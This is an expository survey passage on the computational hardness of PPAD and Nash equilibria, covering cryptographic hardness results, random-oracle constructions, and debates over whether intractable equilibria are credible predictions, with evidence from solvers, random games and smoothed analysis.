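Writing the hidden line into an oracle that every algorithm may consult turns bounds like these into statements about complexity classes. In *The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems*, Beame, Cook and colleagues (1997) proved that PPAD, PPADS, PPA and PPP are all different relative to any generic oracle, roughly one with no special pattern. They used a theorem that if one class lies inside another relative to a generic oracle, then the first class's complete problem reduces to the second's by a black-box reduction, which only queries its input. The opponent's strategy above likewise gives an oracle relative to which PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. A proof that PPAD is easy would therefore have to use some fact that fails when algorithms can consult such an oracle.

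An actual input to End-of-Line is a pair of circuits, which an algorithm can read. The opponent's made-up answers may not come from any small circuit, so the argument does not apply to algorithms that are given the circuits. Babichenko's bound has the same limitation. Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth showed that polynomially many queries are enough to find an approximate equilibrium of a game with a short description, although their method needs a lot of computation between queries.

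Algorithms that read the input can also be faster than those that only query it. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis beat the query bound for End-of-Line when the number of gates is proportional to $n$ and $n$ is large enough.

In 1994 Papadimitriou called the black-box assumption "rather unsatisfying", even though every algorithm then proposed for Brouwer fixed points satisfied it. He offered PPAD-completeness as a different kind of evidence. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (Rubinstein, 2014) connected the two kinds of evidence by using circuits in the 1989 construction. Each line of an End-of-Line graph becomes a tube, and every point that the map moves by less than $1/88$ lies at the end of one. Finding such a point is PPAD-hard, even though the map never stretches distances by more than a factor of 80. This result leaves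 open whether End-of-Line is hard for an algorithm that can read the circuits.

### Turning a long computation into a line

Cryptographers try to build problems that stay hard even when everyone can read the program. To build a hard instance of End-of-Line, we can start with a computation that passes through the states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$, where $T$ is exponentially large and nobody can find $x_T$ much faster than by running every step. We want these states to form the line, but there are two obstacles.

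One is that End-of-Line also needs a predecessor circuit, and the steps may be hard to reverse. We get around this by storing several states in each string. A move adds or erases one state $x_t$, and is allowed only while the string also contains $x_{t-1}$ (the first state, $x_0$, is always available). Every move can then be undone. For example, we can reach $x_3$ without storing more than two states at once:

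$$\{x_1\} \to \{x_1, x_2\} \to \{x_2\} \to \{x_2, x_3\}.$$

With room for $k$ states we can reach $x_{2^k-1}$, so a hundred are enough for more than $10^{30}$ steps.

The other obstacle is that somebody could make up a state that never occurs in the computation. It would lie on a different line, whose ends might be easy to find. Each state therefore has to come with a proof that it is $x_t$. The circuits check the proofs and isolate any string that contains an invalid one. If nobody can find a false proof in practice, the only end anyone can hope to find is the one containing $x_T$.

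### From obfuscation to learning with errors

Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen carried this out in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (2015) using program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is unintelligible. The basic idea is to let $x_t$ be the number $t$ together with a signature made with a secret key. The successor circuit checks the signature on $t$ and signs $t+1$. Without the key, we can't sign $T$ directly. The circuit contains the key, so the obfuscation has to hide it.

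Earlier proposals assumed an ideal obfuscator that reveals only a program's outputs, which is impossible for some programs. Bitansky and colleagues needed only indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equal-sized programs that always give the same output. They also assumed one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) that resist even sub-exponential attacks. In *Revisiting the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (2015), Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan tried to weaken these assumptions. Attackers had broken many early obfuscators, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai became the first to base one on better-studied assumptions.

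Choudhuri, Hubacek and colleagues avoided obfuscation in *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir* (2019) by using proofs that require no secret key. Their long computation sums a polynomial $p$ over all $2^n$ ways to set its variables to 0 or 1. Such a sum can count the satisfying assignments of a formula.

In the sumcheck protocol, a prover convinces a verifier that the total is $v$. The prover first sends the polynomial

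$$q(X) = \sum_{x_2, \dots, x_n \in \{0,1\}} p(X, x_2, \dots, x_n),$$

and the verifier checks that $q(0) + q(1) = v$. The verifier then picks a random number $r$ from a large finite field, and the prover has to show that the sum with $x_1 = r$ equals $q(r)$. This leaves one variable fewer, and after $n$ rounds the verifier only has to compute a single value of $p$. If $v$ is wrong, the prover must send a wrong $q$. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the claim about $q(r)$ is almost certainly false too.

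Each vertex of an End-of-Line graph is a fixed string, so a proof stored there has no verifier to pick $r$. Under the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, $r$ is computed by applying a hash function to the prover's messages. Choudhuri and colleagues showed how to build the resulting proof in exponentially many small steps, so that every intermediate state includes a proof that it is correct. Anyone who finds an end of a line has therefore either counted the satisfying assignments or found a convincing proof of a false claim.

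The heuristic is sound if the hash function is completely random, but it can fail with a real one. For a long time, it was known to fail only for protocols designed to make it fail. Rothblum presents a practical attack in *How to prove false statements*.

Later papers removed the heuristic assumption by constructing hash functions for which the method provably works if the learning with errors problem is hard. In this problem, someone chooses a secret vector $s$ of whole numbers modulo $q$ and publishes many random vectors $a$, each with the value of $a \cdot s + e$ modulo $q$, where $e$ is a small random error. The task is to find $s$. Without the errors, we could find it by solving linear equations.

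Ruta Jawale, Yael Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang proved in 2021 that PPAD is hard if learning with errors resists sub-exponential attacks. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2022) bases hardness on learning with errors and the assumption that computing $g^{2^T}$ modulo $N$ takes about $T$ squarings for anyone who doesn't know the factors of $N$. Kalai, Alex Lombardi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proved PPAD hard under a Diffie–Hellman assumption in 2023.

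In 2025, Liyan Chen, Cody Freitag, Zhengzhong Jin and Daniel Wichs used learning with errors to construct short proofs for all polynomial-time computations, and applied them to PPAD. Nobody can feasibly find two valid proofs of the same statement in their system. Otherwise, a second proof of a state would give a second string for it, and possibly an extra line with an end that is easy to find.

These results give a way to generate hard instances at random, which PPAD-completeness alone does not. If the assumptions hold, the reduction to games turns these instances into two-player games whose equilibria no efficient algorithm can find, except with tiny probability.

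### One-way functions and random oracles

The hardness of learning with errors is enough to build public-key encryption, which seems to require more than one-way functions. Basing the hardness of PPAD on one-way functions alone would therefore be a stronger result.

For TFNP as a whole, this nearly works. Pavel Hubáček, Moni Naor and Eylon Yogev proved in 2017 that if some problem in NP is hard on average, then so is some problem in TFNP. Tim Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) present the result. Suppose a random string $r$ encodes a solvable instance with probability at least $1/10$. We fix a list of random strings $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and ask for a solution to any one of the instances that $r \oplus s_1, \dots, r \oplus s_k$ encode, where $\oplus$ flips the bits of $r$ at the positions where $s_i$ has a 1. If $k$ is a large enough multiple of the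 length of $r$, then with high probability at least one of these instances is solvable for every $r$, so the problem is total. It is still hard, because each of the $k$ instances is random on its own. Fixing the list without random choices requires a further assumption. The result doesn't conflict with Megiddo's argument, which concerns worst-case hardness.

The resulting problem isn't known to be in PPAD or any of the other standard classes. Alon Rosen, Gil Segev and Ido Shahaf showed that any black-box construction of hard PPAD instances from one-way functions must produce instances with a nearly exponential number of solutions. The constructions from long computations are designed to produce a single line, which has only one solution, so they can't be adapted into black-box constructions from one-way functions.

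*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, November 2026) proves that PPAD is hard on average in the random oracle model, without any further assumption. A random oracle is a random function that everyone can query. It is one-way, but black-box methods can't turn it into public-key encryption.

Their problem has a large number of points, each with a random label from 1 to $\tau$ or a blank, and a family of sets of $\ell$ points. The task is to find a set in which no label occurs exactly once. One special set, $e^*$, has only blanks and doesn't count as an answer. To see that there is always another, let $n_i(e)$ be the number of points in $e$ with label $i$, and define

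$$p_e = \prod_{i=1}^{\tau} \bigl(1 - n_i(e)\bigr).$$

The product $p_e$ is zero exactly when some label occurs only once in $e$. Fleming and colleagues adapt a family of sets from Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry, and give each set a sign, $+1$ or $-1$. For any group of at most $\tau$ points, the signs of the sets that contain the whole group add up to zero. If we multiply out the products, each term depends on at most $\tau$ points, so all the terms cancel in the signed sum of the $p_e$. But $p_{e^*} = 1$, so some other $p_e$ must be nonzero, and that $e$ is an answer. The problem is in PPAD because we can pair the cancelling terms efficiently, and the pairs give the edges of an End-of-Line graph.

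The answers are hard to find because $\ell$ is only about three times $\tau$. In a typical set, many labels occur exactly once, and the probability that none does is exponentially small. The sets also overlap so little that a few queries can't reveal most of the labels in many sets at once. The authors gave ChatGPT 6 two of their other results, and it found this proof, which they then simplified.

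One of those results is that UEOPL, the class for problems with a single line, is different, because a solver with unlimited time to compute between queries can solve its instances with probability at least $2/3$ using polynomially many queries. The solver jumps along the line, combining two short jumps into one twice as long. Either it can find where the long jump lands with a few queries, or it can find two possible landing places, which proves that there is a second line and so counts as a solution. All earlier cryptographic evidence that PPAD is hard came from hard problems in UEOPL, so a random oracle alone could not have provided it. The other result is that a variant of PPP does not reduce to PLS in this setting if the reduction uses no private coin tosses. ChatGPT 6 extended this result to PPA.

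Replacing the random oracle with a real hash function gives ordinary End-of-Line instances, but the proof of hardness no longer applies. It is an open question whether a standard cryptographic assumption can replace the oracle.

### Is the evidence weaker than for NP?

PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. P = NP would make PPAD easy, but a fast algorithm for PPAD isn't known to imply P = NP, so nobody can consistently be more confident that PPAD is hard than that P ≠ NP. Researchers have also spent far more effort on NP-complete problems.

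*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* replies that End-of-Line allows arbitrary circuits, which seem hard for a polynomial-time algorithm to analyse. This isn't convincing by itself, because Soleymani and Farina's quasi-polynomial algorithm for contraction maps also accepts arbitrary circuits, and it avoids analysing them by evaluating them at relatively few points. But the query bounds rule out such an algorithm for End-of-Line. A fast algorithm would therefore have to extract information from the circuits that it couldn't get by running them, even from circuits that cryptographers designed to hide such information.

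The cryptographic results are the stronger reply, since NP-hardness by itself doesn't give a way to generate hard instances. But the main evidence for the assumptions behind them is that many people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms. Such failures have been weaker evidence since the autumn of 2026, when simple stochastic games turned out to be in P after decades of unsuccessful attempts.

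## Whether an intractable equilibrium can be a prediction or a design goal

Economists used Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour long before anyone asked how long it takes to find one. If some problems in PPAD have no fast algorithm, then no fast algorithm finds an equilibrium in every two-player game. Many computer scientists conclude from this that Nash equilibrium can't be a general prediction of what people will do. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, found economists reluctant to accept this conclusion, often for good reasons.

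### The argument from intractability

The argument has three premises:

1. Players or markets reach an equilibrium only through some process, such as reasoning, bargaining or trial and error.
2. That process is a computation, and a computer could carry it out without taking vastly longer.
3. No feasible computation finds an equilibrium in every game.

In some games, then, the players won't reach an equilibrium in any reasonable time, so Nash equilibrium is not a credible prediction for games in general, though it could still be right for any particular game.

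The third premise rests on PPAD-completeness and on the evidence, partly cryptographic, that PPAD is hard. Roughgarden defends the second by arguing that there is no reason to think a program couldn't imitate how a person chooses a strategy, even if we don't understand how the person does it. If each decision takes at most $t$ steps to imitate, and $m$ players make $T$ decisions each, a computer can simulate the whole interaction in about $mTt$ steps. If a group of people always reached equilibrium after polynomially many decisions, simulating them would therefore be a polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria. Roughgarden knows of no evidence that people are better at finding equilibria than polynomial-time algorithms are.

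This kind of criticism goes back at least to 1957, when Michael Rabin described a game of three moves. Player 1 names a whole number $i$, player 2 names $j$, and player 1 names $k$. Player 1 wins if $g(k) = i + j$, where $g$ is a fixed computable function. Rabin chose $g$ so that infinitely many numbers are missing from its values, but no program can list infinitely many of them. Player 2 can always win by choosing $j$ so that $i + j$ is missing. A program that did this for every $i$ would list infinitely many missing numbers, so no program can play a winning strategy for player 2.

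Later critics asked what players can compute in a reasonable time. Roughgarden credits Gilboa and Zemel with being the first, in 1989, to give computational complexity as a reason to prefer correlated equilibrium to Nash equilibrium. Papadimitriou made efficient computation a general requirement for solution concepts. In a 2007 chapter of *Algorithmic Game Theory*, he quoted Kamal Jain, a computer scientist at Microsoft: "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market."

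The remark circulates in several wordings. In *Technical Perspective*, the game theorist Ehud Kalai (2009) phrased it as a question that people who use Nash equilibrium ask, "If my computer cannot compute it, how can players in the market do ..." He added that the hardness results hold even for an algorithm that coordinates all the players centrally. Real players are dispersed and lack that coordination.

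### Predicting, advising and designing

The strength of the argument depends on what the equilibrium is used for. To predict behaviour, an economist needs the players to reach an equilibrium and needs to work out which one they will reach, and hardness puts both in doubt.

Explaining past behaviour is easier, because checking an equilibrium is easier than finding one. Suppose $n$ bidders with independent private values take part in many first-price auctions, and we can see their bids. Let $G(b)$ be the fraction of bids below $b$, and let $g(b)$ be its derivative. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ wins with probability $G(b)^{n-1}$, and so chooses $b$ to maximize $(v-b)\,G(b)^{n-1}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

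$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}.$$

In 2000 Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed how to use this formula to estimate bidders' values. For example, if there are two bidders and bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50, then $G(b)/g(b) = b$, so someone who bids 30 values the item at 60. The method assumes the bidders are in equilibrium but does not need to compute one. Predicting what the same people would bid under different rules does require finding an equilibrium of the new game.

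Equilibrium is most useful as advice to a single player when the game is two-player and zero-sum, because an equilibrium strategy then guarantees a minimum average payoff whatever the opponent does. These are also the games that linear programming solves. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points. Even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand against this strategy.

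In other games, a player can follow equilibrium advice exactly and still do badly, as the two friends do if they play their parts of different pure equilibria. If we know what the others will do, we only need a best reply, which is easy to find from a payoff table. Otherwise, we may not be able to learn what they will do from an equilibrium. An adviser can therefore often do without an equilibrium. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker with strategies that nobody had shown to be close to an equilibrium. An adviser to all the players at once can recommend a correlated equilibrium instead.

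A designer has the most freedom, because they can choose a game that is easy to solve. Roughgarden gives the example of matching 1,000 medical graduates to 1,000 hospitals so that no graduate and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. In David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's algorithm, each graduate applies to hospitals in order of preference, and each hospital keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest. No graduate applies to the same hospital twice, so there are at most a million applications, although there are more than $10^{2500}$ possible matchings. The graduates don't need to calculate anything, because they can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

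Roughgarden therefore asks that the designer be able to run a mechanism and that the participants be able to play it without difficult computations. Jain made a similar point in comments on Fortnow's *Interface Between Computer Science and Economics* (2009), attributing part of the appeal of search advertising auctions to their simplicity.

PPAD-completeness doesn't rule out a mechanism that computes an equilibrium centrally, as Wharton's course allocation system does. The designer only has to solve the instances that arise, and can check the result before using it. But the search isn't guaranteed to succeed, so the designer also needs a fallback.

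### Equilibrium as a resting point

Some economists would reject the first premise. They think an equilibrium describes where a market stays once it is there, and a theory of equilibrium need not explain how the market got there. Nash's 1950 thesis included an interpretation in which players belong to large populations, need not know much about the game, and gradually learn from experience which actions work best. Similarly, Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that an expert billiard player makes shots *as if* calculating the angles, and that we should judge a theory by its predictions.

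A computer can simulate learning from experience, so if Nash's populations always settled quickly, we could find equilibria quickly by simulating them. Results on learning dynamics also suggest that these populations often don't settle. Friedman's analogy has a similar weakness. Billiard players can learn from practice because practice solves their problem, but hardness results are evidence that no rule of thumb quickly finds equilibria in all games.

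These replies don't show that actual markets are out of equilibrium. A market may be an easy instance, or it may have inherited an equilibrium, as drivers inherit the custom of keeping to one side of the road. But if conditions keep changing, players have to find new equilibria before the old ones are out of date. In *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008) argue that equilibrium models predict well in some situations and not in others, and that we should use evidence to tell which are which.

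Hardness results are also irrelevant to small games. If two players have five actions each, each player can mix over any of 31 sets of actions, so there are only $31^2 = 961$ pairs of sets, and a laptop can try them all. The results matter for large markets and for games in which a strategy consists of many separate decisions.

Players might also settle for an approximate equilibrium, but no known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of 1%, even for two players. And an approximate equilibrium may be far from every exact one, in which case the exact equilibria don't describe what the players do.

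### Solvers on test games

The most common objection is that hardness results concern the worst case. Ehud Kalai notes that a game constructed to defeat an algorithm is unlikely to arise in practice. Jain himself called worst-case analysis pessimistic and economists' assumption that people are rational optimistic, and hoped the two fields would meet in the middle.

One way to test the objection is to run algorithms on games that nobody designed to be difficult. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham did this in *Simple Search Methods for Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (2004). They used GAMUT, a program that generates many kinds of games from the literature, such as price competition between firms and wars of attrition. Most of the two-player games had hundreds of actions per player, and some had 1,000.

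Their algorithm guesses which actions each player uses and tests each guess by linear programming. It starts with guesses in which both players use the same small number of actions. With 300 actions per player, there are 90,000 guesses with one action each, about two billion with two each, and about twenty trillion with three each. The algorithm skips any guess that includes an action that is always worse than another against the actions the opponent might be using.

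This search compared well with the Lemke–Howson algorithm. A version for more than two players also did well against two established methods, simplicial subdivision and the Govindan–Wilson algorithm. The search succeeded mainly because many of the GAMUT games have equilibria in which the players use only a few actions.

In 2005 Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Conitzer tried a different approach. For each action $i$, let $x_i$ be its probability and $r_i$ the amount by which its payoff falls short of the best. At equilibrium, at least one of the two must be zero. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, we can express this with a variable $b_i$ that must be 0 or 1:

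$$x_i \le 1 - b_i, \qquad r_i \le b_i.$$

The action is unused if $b_i = 1$ and a best reply if $b_i = 0$. Everything else is linear, so a standard mixed integer programming solver can search for an equilibrium.

On GAMUT games, their method was faster than Lemke–Howson but slower than Porter and colleagues' search. They then generated games in which every equilibrium uses a medium number of actions. On these, their method was far faster than Porter and colleagues' search, but no longer faster than Lemke–Howson. The ranking of the algorithms depends on the test games, so success on one collection is limited evidence about another.

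Later tests of approximation algorithms, on games with up to 2,000 actions per player, exposed another weakness of GAMUT. Many of its games have pure equilibria or other approximate equilibria that are easy to find, so they hardly test the algorithms. A search for harder games found one on which every algorithm in the comparison had an error of at least 0.3189. The best guarantee at the time was 0.3393, so games close to the worst case exist.

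For three or more players, newer solvers treat the equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations and inequalities. One was faster than all the methods its developers tried from Gambit, a standard software package for game theory. Another repeatedly divides the space of strategies into smaller regions and discards those that can't contain an equilibrium. It was substantially faster than earlier methods that are guaranteed to find an equilibrium eventually.

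These experiments support the worst-case objection for many two-player games with hundreds of actions. But the test games come from textbooks and random generators, and nobody has shown that they resemble the games people play in markets. The solvers also take every player's payoffs as input, so their success shows that an economist who knows the payoffs can often compute an equilibrium, but not that the players can find it themselves.

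### Random games

We can also study the typical case mathematically by drawing the payoffs at random. Suppose each of two players has $n$ actions and all payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. A given cell has the highest row payoff in its column with probability $1/n$ and the highest column payoff in its row with probability $1/n$, so it is a pure equilibrium with probability $1/n^2$. There are $n^2$ cells, so the expected number of pure equilibria is one. For large $n$, the number of pure equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability that there is none is about $1/e$, or 37%.

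In 2007, Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that, with probability at least $1 - C/\log n$ for some constant $C$, a random game with $n$ actions per player has an equilibrium in which each player uses just two actions. Their algorithm therefore tries small sets of actions first. It always finds an equilibrium, and with high probability it takes time at most proportional to $n^3\log\log n$. However, the bound on the probability that no such two-action equilibrium exists shrinks slowly, and halving it requires squaring the number of actions.

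The result depends heavily on the payoffs being independent. In a random zero-sum game, where one player's payoff determines the other's, equilibria typically spread probability over many actions. Linear programming still solves these games, but not games that are merely similar to them. In the solver experiments, the hardest families included games where the two payoffs in each cell are correlated.

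Real games also have structure that independent draws almost never produce. In a congestion game, for example, a driver's delay is the same in many different combinations of routes, but two independent draws from a continuous distribution are almost never equal. Roughgarden points out that for many classes of structured games, a random game has zero probability of belonging to the class, so a theorem about random games need not apply to games in those classes. He prefers to identify the structure of real games and then prove that games with this structure are easy or hard.

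### Games with a little noise

Smoothed analysis lies between the worst case and the random case. An adversary chooses any game, and we then add a random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ to each payoff. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if its expected running time on the noisy game is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\sigma$, whichever game the adversary chose. Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity, so it was natural to hope for a similar result about Lemke–Howson, which uses the same kind of pivots.

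Chen, Deng and Teng showed that no algorithm for two-player equilibria is likely to have this property. Suppose one did. Given any game and an error $\varepsilon$, we could add noise with $\sigma = \varepsilon/2$ and find an exact equilibrium of the noisy game. The gain from a deviation is the difference between two payoffs, and the noise changes each by at most $\varepsilon/2$. A deviation that gains nothing in the noisy game therefore gains at most $\varepsilon$ in the original, so we have an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the original game.

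The expected running time would be polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Since finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when $\varepsilon$ is $1/n$, every problem in PPAD would then have a randomized polynomial-time algorithm.

This proof requires noise that shrinks as the game grows. With noise of a fixed size, such as 1% of the payoff range, it would give only an approximate equilibrium with a fixed error, which we can already find in quasi-polynomial time. In 2020 Shant Boodaghians, Joshua Brakensiek, Samuel Hopkins and Rubinstein used a different method to prove that the problem remains PPAD-hard, under randomized reductions, for some constant amount of noise. They add a random zero-sum game to the hard one, which forces both players to spread their probabilities over many actions. The noise then largely averages out, but the structure that makes the game hard remains.

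Hard games therefore have other hard games near them, so a small error in measuring the payoffs would not remove the difficulty. This weakens the worst-case objection but does not refute it, because the games that arise in practice may be far from the hard ones.

### Choices that people can compute

Some economists have responded by building limits on computation into the theory itself, for example by restricting players' memory. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each always gains by defecting. If they play a known number of times, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation becomes possible if the players' strategies have too little memory to count the rounds. But this approach limits only the resources for carrying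 out a strategy, not those for choosing one, and Roughgarden notes that choosing the best such strategy can be NP-hard.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, starts with a single person. To the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, he adds an axiom that rules out behaviour only if a polynomial-time algorithm for it is believed not to exist. He finds that the people who can satisfy both this axiom and the usual axioms of expected utility are those who use forms of *choice bracketing*, which means dividing a large decision into smaller ones and making each without regard to the rest.

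For example, suppose you have ten tickets, and exactly one of eleven events will occur. You can use each ticket to bet either on a common event, which has probability 10%, or on that ticket's own event, which has probability 9%. You need one winning ticket, and further wins are worth nothing. If you consider each ticket separately, you bet on the common event with every ticket and win with probability 10%. If you bet on it once and use the other nine tickets on their own events, you win with probability $10\% + 9 \times 9\% = 91\%$.

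The best choice is easy to see here, but not in general. Suppose instead that each event makes several tickets win, depending on how you used them. We can then translate any formula into such a problem. Each ticket is a variable, its two bets are true and false, and each event is a clause that pays if at least one of its literals is true. If the events are equally likely, your best choice satisfies as many clauses as possible, and finding it is NP-hard.

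One simple rule for the ten tickets is to go through them in order and count only the events that no earlier ticket covers. This takes little computation and wins with probability 91%. Such a rule may treat identical tickets differently depending on their order, and in general no single utility function explains its choices. Camara proved that someone with limited computing power can be better off using heuristics that look irrational to an observer. For many utility functions that are hard to maximize, every tractable and consistent way of choosing sometimes obtains only a tiny fraction of the best possible value, while some tractable but inconsistent ways always obtain at least a fixed fraction.

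If people can't always maximize their own utility even when nobody else is involved, intractability is a problem for the assumption of rational choice as well as for Nash equilibrium. Camara (2023) observes that economists have insisted that choices be rational but have been less careful about whether they are tractable. One reason is that there is no agreed theory of what people do when a problem is too hard for them. His axiom avoids that question because it concerns only what people *can* do.

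### Avoiding only the worst action

A less demanding solution concept is not necessarily more plausible. Ahunbay and colleagues proved that deciding whether players who don't randomize can all avoid their strictly worst action is NP-complete, and so no easier than deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists.

The proof is short. Take a circuit with several inputs, each 0 or 1, and suppose that we want to know whether any input makes it output 1. Represent each input by a group of three players, numbered 1, 2 and 3, who each choose 0, 1 or 2. Normally, player $\ell$ in a group earns the remainder when we divide

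$$\ell + (\text{the sum of the group's choices})$$

by 3. The three remainders are always 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so one player in each group earns 0. That player would earn more from either of the other actions, and so is playing the worst one.

The exception is that every player gets a bonus of 4 if all the members of each group agree on 0 or on 1 and these values make the circuit output 1. Anyone who switched would break the agreement and lose the bonus, so nobody is playing their worst action. The players can therefore all avoid their worst actions exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1. The same construction works for any fixed number of actions, with groups of the corresponding size.

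Ahunbay and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the interaction between players as well as from the demand that each do the best they can. If tractability is a minimum requirement for a solution concept, as they take Gilboa, Zemel and Camara to argue, then every concept that guarantees this much to all players in such games fails that requirement.

The conclusion depends on applying the requirement to all players. By their threshold for excusing some of the players, if everyone has 100 actions, it is computationally easy to let 99% of players avoid their worst action but NP-hard to give even 2% a best reply. A prediction that most people avoid serious mistakes is therefore computationally easy, unlike a prediction of equilibrium.

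Hardness also disappears in some games where players affect only a few others. Suppose each player has three neighbours, and all players choose at random among $m$ actions. Each then plays a strictly worst action with probability at most $1/m$. Whether this happens to one player depends only on that player's choice and the neighbours' choices, so it is linked to the same event for at most nine other players. The Lovász local lemma, a standard result about rare events with few links between them, guarantees that all these events can fail to occur together if

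$$\frac{e\,(9+1)}{m} \le 1,$$

which holds for 28 or more actions. A randomized algorithm can also find such choices in polynomial time, by repeatedly redrawing the choices that affect a player who is doing as badly as possible. Ahunbay and colleagues identified a class of graphical games with many actions in which everyone can always avoid their worst action, and a randomized algorithm quickly finds a way to do so, although deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists remains NP-complete.
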